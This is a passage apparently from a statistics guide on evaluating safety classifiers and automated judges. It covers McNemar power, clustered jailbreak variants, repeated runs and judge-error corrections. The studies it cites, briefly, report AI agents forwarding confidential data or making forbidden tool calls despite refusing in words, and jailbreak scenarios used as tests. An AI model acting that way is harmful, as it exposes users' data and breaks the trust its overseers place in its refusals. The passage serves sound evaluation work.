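Non-inferiority tests usually need more prompts than evaluators expect. If C's true recall equalled A's and the two classifiers disagreed on one prompt in twelve, as they did here, evaluators would need roughly 210 harmful prompts for C to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. If C's true recall were 1.7 points lower than A's, as observed, they would need about 460.

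With enough data, a classifier can pass this test and still be significantly worse. Suppose A and C labelled 1,200 harmful prompts and the discordant pairs split 60 to 36 in A's favour. The McNemar p-value would be 0.02, and the upper bound on the loss would be 3.3 points. C would be significantly worse than A, but by less than the developer agreed to accept.

### How large a difference the test can find

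The power of McNemar's test depends on the number of discordant pairs, not directly on the number of items. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant pairs, because even a 5-to-0 split gives 2/32 = 0.0625. With exactly six, the same classifier must be correct on all of them (2/64 = 0.031).

In *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026), a model answered 108 of 120 clinical questions correctly from a case description alone and 112 when it also received structured notes. Only six questions were discordant (answered correctly in one condition but not the other), so the split must have been 5 to 1 in favour of the notes, which gives an exact p-value of 0.22. The paper notes that its test has low power but gives no interval for the difference. The Bonett–Price formula gives an interval from −1.2 to 7.8 percentage points, so the notes may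 have been useless or quite helpful.

A and B disagreed on 15% of the harmful prompts. At that rate, a category of 20 prompts would contain three discordant pairs on average, too few for any significant result. An evaluator who compares classifiers one category at a time on such a benchmark will nearly always find no significant difference, even when one exists.

The next table shows the differences that can be detected with larger sets. The third column gives the smallest observed difference with an exact p-value below 0.05 when the number of discordant pairs equals its expected value. The last column gives the true difference that the exact test would detect in 80% of samples, to the nearest half point.

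| Items | Discordant pairs expected | Smallest significant difference | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10% of items) | 8 points (9 to 1) | 9 points |
| 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 points (15 to 5) | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 40 (10%) | 3.5 points (27 to 13) | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 20 (20% of items) | 10 points (15 to 5) | 13 points |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 7 points (27 to 13) | 9 points |
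| 400 | 80 (20%) | 5 points (50 to 30) | 6.5 points |

Halving the detectable difference requires roughly four times as many items, which for recall means harmful prompts. For a fixed number of items, a given difference is harder to detect when the classifiers disagree more often, because the extra disagreements go in both directions and add noise. Two versions of the same classifier, which agree on most prompts, are therefore easier to tell apart than two unrelated classifiers with the same gap in recall.

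The result of comparing A and B was partly luck. If their true rates matched the observed table, a repeat with 120 fresh harmful prompts would give an exact p-value below 0.05 only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take around 180 harmful prompts, or more if some of them are related. An evaluator planning a comparison needs to estimate how often the two classifiers disagree, and can do this without labelling any prompts by running both classifiers on them. If the prompts are all harmful or all benign, every disagreement between two yes-or-no classifiers is a discordant pair, whichever classifier is right.

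### A guardrail comparison with paired intervals

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests four guardrails for AI agents that operate a computer. Each guardrail receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The benchmark has 324 actions with human labels, of which 80 are allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe. Three of the guardrails are general models with a safety prompt. The fourth, DeAction, is a published guardrail built on one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

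Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan resampled the 324 actions 10,000 times, keeping all the guardrails' answers to each action together, to get a paired interval for each difference in accuracy.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over GPT 5.1 | 16.6 ± 5.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 ± 5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over DeAction | 21.9 ± 5.6 points |
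| GPT 5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 ± 6.2 points |
| GPT 5.1 over DeAction | 5.3 ± 7.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 over DeAction | 2.2 ± 5.6 points |

Gemini was clearly ahead at 79.9% accuracy, but the order of the other three is uncertain. A bootstrap is acceptable here because the set has over 300 items and the guardrails often disagreed. The width of the interval for the difference between GPT 5.1 and Claude implies that only one of them was right on about 105 actions. Treating their scores as independent would have given an interval of ± 7.5 points instead of ± 6.2, and narrowing it to ± 6.2 would then have required nearly 50% more actions.

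Claude and DeAction are only 2.2 points apart in overall accuracy, but Claude recognised 48% of the unsafe actions and DeAction 21%, a difference that matters more for safety. Those rates correspond to about 61 and 27 of the 128 unsafe actions. Even if the two classifiers recognised none of the same unsafe actions, the case least favourable to finding a difference, the discordant pairs would split 61 to 27 and the exact McNemar p-value would be below 0.001. The overall accuracies are close because DeAction did better across the other two labels.

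Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran an agent on 45 complete tasks, with and without the Gemini guardrail. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 with the guardrail, which turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another. These two runs are the only discordant pairs for unsafe completion, and the exact p-value is 0.5. The guardrail also stopped one run that had been safe and successful without it, so both conditions had 28 safe successes.

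## Related prompts and repeated runs

The intervals and tests so far treat Classifier A's 120 harmful prompts as 120 independent draws. Many safety benchmarks don't fit that assumption. They often contain several versions of each seed request, made by paraphrasing it, translating it or putting it into a series of jailbreak templates. Others contain several turns of one conversation or several responses to one prompt. A classifier that misses one version of a request will probably miss some of the others too, so another version adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster.

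### How much information related prompts carry

Suppose the 120 harmful prompts come from 30 seed requests with four variants each. Classifier A misses all four variants of one seed, two variants each of two other seeds, and one variant each of four more, which accounts for its 12 misses. It flags every variant of the remaining 23 seeds.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results for two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all the items in a cluster always give the same result. With a miss rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.4, a classifier that misses one variant of a seed has a 46% chance of missing any other given variant.

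This correlation increases the variance of the measured recall. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of results from the same cluster has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). In clusters of m items, every item has m − 1 relatives, so the total for n items contains n variances and n(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the proportion:

Var(p̂) = [n × p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p)]/n² = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

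The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information. For ρ = 0.4 and four variants per seed, the design effect is 2.2 and the effective sample size is 120/2.2, or about 55. Using 55 instead of 120 widens the Wilson interval for Classifier A's recall from 83.3–94.2% to 79.2–95.5%.

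An evaluator can estimate ρ from the results with an analysis of variance. Let B be m times the variance of the seeds' scores, and W the average variance within a seed. For Classifier A, B is 0.200 and W is 0.056, so

ρ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W) = 0.39

The correlation depends on the benchmark and on the model. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for clusters, using results from Anthropic's models on three capability tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. MGSM is the closest of the three to a translated safety benchmark, since its 2,500 questions are translations of 250 maths problems. Its ratio was 1.88, which is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as roughly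 700 independent ones.

### Intervals that allow for clusters

Several methods can replace the ordinary interval. The table applies them to Classifier A's results.

| Method | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| Wilson, all 120 prompts treated as independent | 83–94% |
| Wilson, one variant per seed (if A flags 27 of 30) | 74–97% |
| Clustered standard error | 82–98% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 82–97% |
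| Hierarchical bootstrap | 80–98% |
| Adjusted Wilson | 79–96% |

Keeping one random variant per seed restores independence between items, so any method for independent data works. But it throws away three-quarters of the labels, and the score depends on which variants the evaluator draws. Classifier A could miss anywhere from 1 to 7 of the 30. Averaging the four results for each seed uses all the data, but the averages aren't yes-or-no results, so binomial formulas don't apply.

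To calculate a clustered standard error, the evaluator subtracts the overall score from each result, adds up these deviations within each cluster and squares each cluster's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by n. For Classifier A it is √23.2/120, or 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 if the prompts are treated as independent. The method requires neither equal cluster sizes nor an estimate of ρ. To compare two classifiers, Miller applies the same formula to the difference between their results on each item.

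The clustered interval is still the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it has the Wald interval's problems near 0 and 1. It is also unreliable with few clusters, because the standard error is then calculated from only a few squared totals and can easily be much too small. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions, and in the smaller tests the interval contained the true value less often than it should have.

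The cluster bootstrap draws whole seeds with replacement and keeps all four variants of each. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the variants within each chosen seed, which makes the interval wider. Like the ordinary bootstrap, both work for F1 but give an interval of zero width when the classifier makes no mistakes. Anglin reduces this problem by adding one imaginary cluster with one success and one failure before resampling.

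The adjusted Wilson interval uses the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. Anglin also multiplies that sample size by (1.96/t)² to allow for the small number of clusters, where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with one fewer degrees of freedom than there are clusters. With 30 seeds, t is 2.05, so the effective sample size falls from 55 to 50. This method depends on the estimate of ρ, which is unreliable when there are few clusters and undefined when there are no misses.

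If Classifier A had flagged all 120 prompts, the evaluator could count the 30 independent seeds instead of the prompts. With no misses on any seed, the exact one-sided upper bound on the share of seeds with a missed variant is 9.5%. The miss rate for individual prompts cannot be higher than that share, so the bound also applies to that rate, whatever ρ is. Treating the 120 prompts as independent would give a bound of 2.5%.

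A beta-binomial model estimates the correlation ρ and the overall recall together. It assumes that each seed has its own recall, drawn from a beta distribution centred on the overall recall, and that the number of flagged variants of a seed follows a binomial distribution. The seeds' recalls cluster more closely around the overall recall as the parameter d increases, and ρ equals 1/(1 + d). The evaluator chooses priors for d and the overall recall, then calculates a credible interval from the posterior.

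In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, this method was the only one with the right coverage at every sample size, though they again drew the data from the method's own priors. Their prior for d implies a 63% chance that ρ is above 0.5 and about a 0.01% chance that it is below 0.1. If an evaluator's prompts are only loosely related, this prior will probably make the interval too wide, and a different prior would be better. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method designed for clustered data, but they did not test the adjusted Wilson interval, which Anglin takes from survey statistics.

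### Anglin's results on nested texts

Anglin simulated 2,000 people who each wrote 60 texts, a structure similar to conversations with many turns. The classifier's accuracy varied from person to person. It averaged 90%, and ρ was about 0.11. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, averaging 3 or 30 texts each.

With 30 texts per person, the unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Although the correlation within clusters is weak (ρ = 0.11), the clusters are large (m = 30), so the design effect is about 4.2. The standard error is therefore about twice what the formula gives, and an interval half as wide as it should be covers the true value in about two-thirds of samples.

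With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the adjusted methods compared as follows:

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size and t correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an imaginary cluster | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an imaginary cluster | 94.7% |

With about 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with an imaginary cluster had coverage close to 95%, while the hierarchical version gave wider intervals than necessary. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for very small clusters and the fully adjusted intervals for larger ones. For recall on four variants per seed, the adjusted Wilson interval is a good default because its coverage was about right in both conditions and it requires no simulation. The simulations covered only one level of accuracy and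 one value of ρ, so they don't show how the methods perform at a recall of 98% or with strongly related prompts.

With 400 labels and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates an interval of ±4.3 points for clusters of 10 texts and ±9.3 points for clusters of 50. When planning an evaluation, it is therefore usually better to write more seeds than more variants of each seed.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Suppose the four variants of each seed come from the same four jailbreak templates. Grouping the prompts by seed supports a claim about new requests in those four templates. A claim about new templates would require treating the templates as a sample too, and four are too few for any of these methods. An evaluator who sets a threshold on part of the benchmark should also keep all the variants of a seed in the same part, because otherwise the test prompts will closely resemble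 the ones used to choose the threshold.

### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

A chat system can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators therefore often collect several responses per prompt. These responses form a cluster, and the harm rate varies for two separate reasons. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce harm, and the same prompt can give different results on different runs. With n prompts and K runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance of the harm rate is

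Var = (V_prompts + V_runs/K)/n

V_prompts is the variance of the true harm probability across prompts, and V_runs is the average variance between runs on the same prompt. Extra runs reduce only V_runs' contribution to the variance of the estimate, while extra prompts reduce both contributions. For yes-or-no results, V_prompts and V_runs sum to p(1 − p), and ρ is V_prompts' share of that total. With n prompts, the effective sample size therefore can't exceed n/ρ, however many runs there are.

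For the chat system with a harm rate of 12%, a ρ of 0.5 between runs would give these standard errors:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.9 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 1.5 points |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 1.3 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.3 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.8 points |

Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error about as much as running the original prompts 100 times. An evaluator who treated 1,500 responses to 300 prompts as independent would report a standard error of 0.8 points instead of the correct 1.5. If a safety classifier always gives a prompt the same label, the correlation between runs of that prompt (ρ) is 1, and repeated runs add no information.

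Some evaluators remove the variation between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly in 60% of runs at normal temperature may answer it correctly every time at zero. This increases the differences between questions and can shift the average score. In a safety test, a prompt that produces harm in one run out of five might appear completely safe at zero.

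Repeated runs are the right way to find such prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts many times at several temperatures. Models with similar scores on a few runs at zero temperature could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial and warns that the resulting uncertainty estimates may be optimistic. The assumption is reasonable for one fixed prompt but not for a claim about other prompts, because the number of prompts still limits the precision, and each of the benchmark's 18 categories has only five.

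### Two safety evaluations with repeated runs

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services. Their benchmark has 44 tasks, 24 of which test for unsafe actions such as forwarding confidential data. They ran each task five times in every condition. In a pilot with 30 runs per task, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48. With that correlation, five runs of each of the 24 safety tasks (120 runs) provide as much information as 41 independent runs.

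Li and colleagues allowed for the correlation between runs of the same task with a cluster bootstrap that resamples tasks. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions in 23% of runs, with an interval of 8–40%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 17–32%. The width of the published interval implies a correlation of nearly 0.9, well above the pilot's value. The pilot used a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a correlation measured on one model may not apply to another.

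The bootstrap fails when agents took no unsafe actions. Several models run without the extra instructions have a reported rate of 0%, mostly because they did very little, and the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0. Counting each task once gives 0 unsafe tasks out of 24, with an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 11.7%.

Li and colleagues justify using five runs per task by reporting a reliability of at least 0.84 from the pilot, based on how closely task difficulty matched between two halves of the runs. But that figure is a projection for ten runs, and the same data give about 0.73 for unsafe actions with five. Even perfect reliability would show only that more runs of these 24 tasks would give the same results, not that the tasks represent the wider range of things agents do.

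Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid harmful tool calls, such as retrieving patient records. They wrote 42 jailbreak scenarios, each in two wordings, and ran each wording three times under each of three monitoring arrangements. This gave about 756 results for each model and system prompt, or 18 per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of results under a neutral system prompt. The reported exact interval, 77–83%, was calculated as if all the results were independent. If the correlation within a scenario were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 80 and the interval about 70–87%.

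Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs make their tests of differences between system prompts too lenient. After a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, 16 of their 18 comparisons were significant. They then repeated the tests on 100 random selections of one run per configuration, which left about 84 results in each group. Of the 16 comparisons, 13 remained significant across the 100 selections.

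This check removes the repeated runs but keeps both wordings of each scenario, so some dependence remains. The tests also err in the opposite direction because they are unpaired, although every system prompt was tested on the same scenarios. A better analysis would average the results for each scenario under each system prompt and compare the 42 pairs of averages.

The largest effects would almost certainly remain significant in such an analysis. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 31% to 73%, a difference of more than four standard errors even with only 42 independent results in each group. The three comparisons that lost significance had the smallest effects of the 16.

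## Errors in the labels and in automated judges

The automated judge labelled 36 of the chat system's 300 responses harmful, a rate of 12% with a Wilson interval of 8.8–16.2%. That interval estimates how often this judge would label the system's responses harmful. Because the judge makes mistakes, the share of responses that are actually harmful may lie outside the interval.

A judge's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it clears, which equals one minus its false-positive rate. To estimate both, an evaluator needs a calibration set of items that people and the judge have each labelled. For example, a judge that flags 34 of 40 harmful items in this set and clears 93 of 100 harmless ones has an estimated sensitivity of 85% and an estimated specificity of 93%.

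A judge with these error rates would call 7% of responses harmful even if none were, and only 53.8% if 60% were. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction when the true harm rate equals (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates. Here that is 0.07/0.22, or 32%. Most chat systems should have a harm rate well below that, so this judge will usually overstate it.

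Collecting more responses doesn't remove the bias from the judge's errors. With 30,000 responses and the same judged rate, the interval would shrink to 11.6–12.4%, still centred on the wrong rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on test sets of 1,000 items. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where false positives and false negatives cancelled.

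### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The judge's harmful labels come from harmful responses that it catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true harm rate,

judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chat system, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.93 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.05/0.78, or 6.4%. At that rate, about 19 of the 300 responses are harmful, and the judge flags about 16 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 281 harmless responses, so more than half of its 36 flags are false alarms. The corrected rate is below the whole Wilson interval for the judged rate.

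Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. The estimate can be negative. If the judge had flagged 15 of the 300 responses, fewer than expected from false alarms alone, the formula would give −2.6%, and the evaluator would report zero.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

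The corrected rate depends on three estimated proportions, and each adds to its variance. With p̂ for the judged rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance as the sum of three terms divided by J²:

| Source | Term | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 responses | p̂(1 − p̂)/300 | 0.000352 | 38% |
| 100 harmless calibration items | (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/100 | 0.000570 | 61% |
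| 40 harmful calibration items | θ² × Se(1 − Se)/40 | 0.000013 | 1% |

The terms add up to 0.000935. Dividing by 0.78² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points.

The harmless calibration items contribute most of the uncertainty because about 94% of the responses are harmless. A one-point error in the specificity estimate moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1. Even an unlimited number of responses would lower the standard error only to 3.1 points, whereas adding 300 harmless items to the calibration set would lower it to 2.9.

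Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using a small pilot to choose the mix of calibration items. For 140 labels, their rule gives roughly 117 harmless and 23 harmful items here, with a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for an equal split.

A simple normal interval for the corrected rate, 6.4% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.3% to 14.1%. The better interval that Lee and colleagues use comes from veterinary epidemiology and extends the Agresti–Coull idea of adding imaginary items:

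1. Add one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes sensitivity 35/42 and specificity 94/102. Add z²/2 of each to the responses, which makes the judged rate 37.9/303.8, or 12.5%.
2. Recalculate the corrected rate from these figures. It becomes 6.1%.
3. Shift the centre by 2z² × [θ × Se(1 − Se)/42 − (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp)/102], using the adjusted values. The shift is −0.4 points, which puts the centre at 5.8%.
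4. Calculate the standard error from the adjusted values and sample sizes (4.2 points), go 1.96 standard errors either way, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

The resulting interval is 0–14.0%. Its lower limit was −2.4% before being cut off at zero, so this method can also give negative values. The method's advantage is its coverage, which stayed close to 95% in 10,000 simulated repetitions at each true rate from 0 to 100%.

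*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates intervals on the logit scale to keep them between 0 and 1. For the chat system, this gives 1.9–19.8%. A logit interval stays above zero whatever the data are, so the lower limit isn't evidence that the true rate is above zero. The judge flagged 12% of the responses and 7% of the harmless calibration items, and a z-test for that difference gives a p-value of 0.16. These counts alone can't rule out that every flag was a false alarm, and the interval that starts at zero reflects this better.

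Reading the flagged responses might settle that question in minutes, so the labels may have gone to the wrong items. If people had labelled 140 randomly chosen responses from the chat system instead of a separate calibration set, and ignored the judge, the standard error at a harm rate of 6.4% would have been 2.1 points, compared with 3.9 using the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge helps under a fixed labelling budget. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction improves on human labels alone only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 6.4%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough at any true rate, although GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on an easier benchmark.

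The correction makes more sense when the calibration labels already exist, or when an evaluator can spread their cost over many test sets.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many judged items with a few human labels, but the labelled items are a random subset of the responses under study. The evaluator runs the judge on every response and labels the subset by hand. The judge's rate minus the human rate on that subset estimates the judge's bias, which the evaluator subtracts from the judge's rate on the remaining responses.

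Suppose people label a random 100 of the 300 responses and find 8 harmful. The judge flagged 14 of the 100, including 7 of those 8, so its rate on this subset is 6 percentage points too high. It flagged 22 of the other 200 responses, or 11%, so the corrected harm rate is 11% − 6% = 5%.

This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the 100 human labels alone. Subtracting the full bias brings in all the noise from the judge's errors. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate and moves it only part of the way:

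θ = human rate + λ × (judged rate on the other items − judged rate on the labelled items)

With n unlabelled and m labelled items, the weight λ that minimises the variance is n/(n + m) times the covariance between human and judge labels, divided by the variance of the judge's labels. Here λ is 2/3 × 0.0588/0.1204 = 0.33. The judge flagged 14% of the labelled responses but only 11% of the unlabelled ones, so the human rate of 8% in the labelled subset is probably a little high. The tuned estimate is 8% + 0.33 × (11% − 14%) = 7.0%, with a standard error of 2.3 points and a logit interval of 3.6–13.2%. When the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate in the labelled subset.

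Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no standard estimator using the same yes-or-no data has a smaller variance than the tuned version. They also prove that plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge, provided the labelled items are a random subset. They compared the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human choices between pairs of chat models, using 10% of the labels for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide and had about the right coverage. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76–96 points wide, and in some cases the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. These judges were much weaker than the one in the invented example, and their weakness exaggerates the difference between the methods.

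Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid when the calibration and test sets have different shares of harmful items, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The separate calibration set above contains 40 harmful items out of 140, and the judge flagged 41 items (34 correctly and 7 wrongly). Its measured bias is only 0.7 points, because misses and false alarms nearly cancel. Subtracting that bias from 12% would give a harm rate of 11.3%, compared with 6.4% from the Rogan–Gladen estimator. An evaluator with a ready-made calibration set should therefore use Rogan–Gladen. An evaluator who can still choose which items to label should draw them at random from the responses and use the tuned estimate.

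### Tests on raw judge labels

Judge errors can also make equally safe systems appear different. Suppose a second chat system has the same harm rate of 6.4%, but often repeats a harmful request before refusing it. The judge mislabels some of these refusals as compliance, so it correctly labels only 88% of the system's harmless responses. It would label 16.7% of the second system's responses harmful, compared with 12% for the first. With 300 separate responses from each system, a standard test would find a significant difference in more than a third of samples. With 3,000 from each, it would find one in almost every sample.

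In simulations of judges with various biases, Arawjo found that high agreement with human raters was a poor safeguard for tests on raw judge scores, though researchers often cite it to defend them. Agreement on yes-or-no labels is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Higher kappa reduced false positives, but a kappa of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect", still came with a false-positive rate of about 37% in one set of conditions. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge can rank items almost as people do but still slightly favour one group, and its consistency makes that small bias easier to detect as a difference between groups. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference kept false positives near 5%.

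Arawjo also built an example from real data, averaging six language models' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while two trained raters' scores did not (p = 0.47), even though the weighted kappa between the models' averaged scores and the human scores was 0.66 on a labelled sample of 30 essays per topic. Correcting the models' scores with those labels raised the p-value to 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

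### How many labels the correction needs

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. Thirty is too few for rare harms. At a harm rate of 6.4%, a random sample of 30 responses contains about two harmful ones on average, and none 14% of the time. The judge would agree with every human label in about 10% of such samples, and the correction would then be calculated as if the judge made no errors. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

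How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. For m labelled items out of N in total, the effective number of human labels is

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

In the example with 100 labels, ρ² is 0.39 and kappa is 0.60, so the 100 labels are worth about 135. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below about 0.2. Evaluators must also tune the judge's prompt on separate items, for the same reason that they must choose a classifier's threshold on separate prompts.

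### One calibration shared between models

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one system's responses and reusing them for other systems can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. When two systems share a calibration, the corrected difference is the judged difference divided by J, so any false difference grows too. The two chat systems above have the same true rate, but their judged rates differ by 4.7 points. Correcting both with the first system's error rates widens that gap to 6.0 points.

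Fiedler found a much larger error in a test of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
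| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

The shared calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ gave the right direction but too large a lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. In biology the problem was clear from these figures, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The invented judge has a far better J, 0.78. But a difference in J that is compatible with zero doesn't make it safe to share a calibration between models. On maths questions the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration gave Gemma a deficit of 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6) when the models were practically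 tied. Small calibration sets can't reliably detect the differences that matter. With 100 harmless items per chat system, the standard error of the difference in specificity is about 4 points, so the 5-point difference that produced the false gap would usually go unnoticed. To compare systems, people should label a random sample of responses from each.

### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. Some disagreements are slips, which a second reading can fix. Others come from truly ambiguous items, such as a question about lethal medicine doses that could come from a nurse or from someone at risk. For ambiguous items, an evaluator has to define what the harm rate measures. It could be the share of responses that most of three trained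 raters call harmful, or each response could be scored by the fraction of raters who call it harmful. Prediction-powered inference works with such fractions, and Arawjo notes that it needs randomly chosen labels but doesn't need noise-free raters. It can't supply an answer where the raters have no common idea of harm.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the contested items affect the results. The evaluator flips their labels in the way that most helps the classifier, then in the way that most hurts it, and recalculates the results each time. In JailbreakBench the experts agreed about 95% of the time, so suppose that annotators disagreed on 12 of the 300 prompts in the invented benchmark. Six of these are labelled "harmful", and Classifier A flags 2 of them. The other six are labelled "benign", and it flags 3 of them.

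| Treatment of the 12 contested prompts | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as published | 108/120 = 90.0% | 9/180 = 5.0% |
| All resolved in A's favour | 111/119 = 93.3% | 6/181 = 3.3% |
| All resolved against A | 106/121 = 87.6% | 11/179 = 6.1% |
| Contested prompts dropped | 106/114 = 93.0% | 6/174 = 3.4% |

The denominators change because a flipped prompt moves from one group to the other. With the published labels, the exact test of whether recall is above 85% gives a p-value of 0.075. The p-value falls to 0.005 in the best case and rises to 0.26 in the worst, so the conclusion depends on how people label a dozen contested prompts. The Wilson intervals for the two extremes together run from 80.6% to 96.6%, compared with 83.3% to 94.2% for the published labels. Both extremes are unlikely, since they assume that every contested label is wrong in the direction that changes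 the result most. A conclusion that holds in both cases does not depend on how the contested prompts are labeled.

Dropping the contested prompts gives almost the best case for A here. Removing ambiguous prompts makes the benchmark easier, because they are often the ones that classifiers get wrong.

Comparisons between classifiers can be just as sensitive to label errors. Classifier A correctly flagged 14 of the 18 harmful prompts on which it and classifier B disagreed, which gives a p-value of 0.031. If annotators decided that two of those 14 prompts were benign, the split would be 12 to 4, the p-value would rise to 0.077, and the two prompts would count as false positives for A.

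Contested labels in a calibration set can have an even larger effect. Suppose a second panel decides that three of the seven supposedly harmless items that the judge flagged are actually harmful. Sensitivity becomes 37/43 and specificity 93/97, and the chat system's corrected harm rate rises from 6.4% to 9.6%. The evaluator should therefore get second opinions, especially on the items labelled harmless. These should also cover a random sample of the items on which the judge and the first annotator agreed, because if only their disagreements are reread, every changed label will make the judge look more accurate.

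## Controlling false discoveries across many tests

Classifier A beat Classifier B with an exact McNemar p-value of 0.031. But a developer choosing a safety classifier usually has more than two candidates, and each extra comparison adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference.

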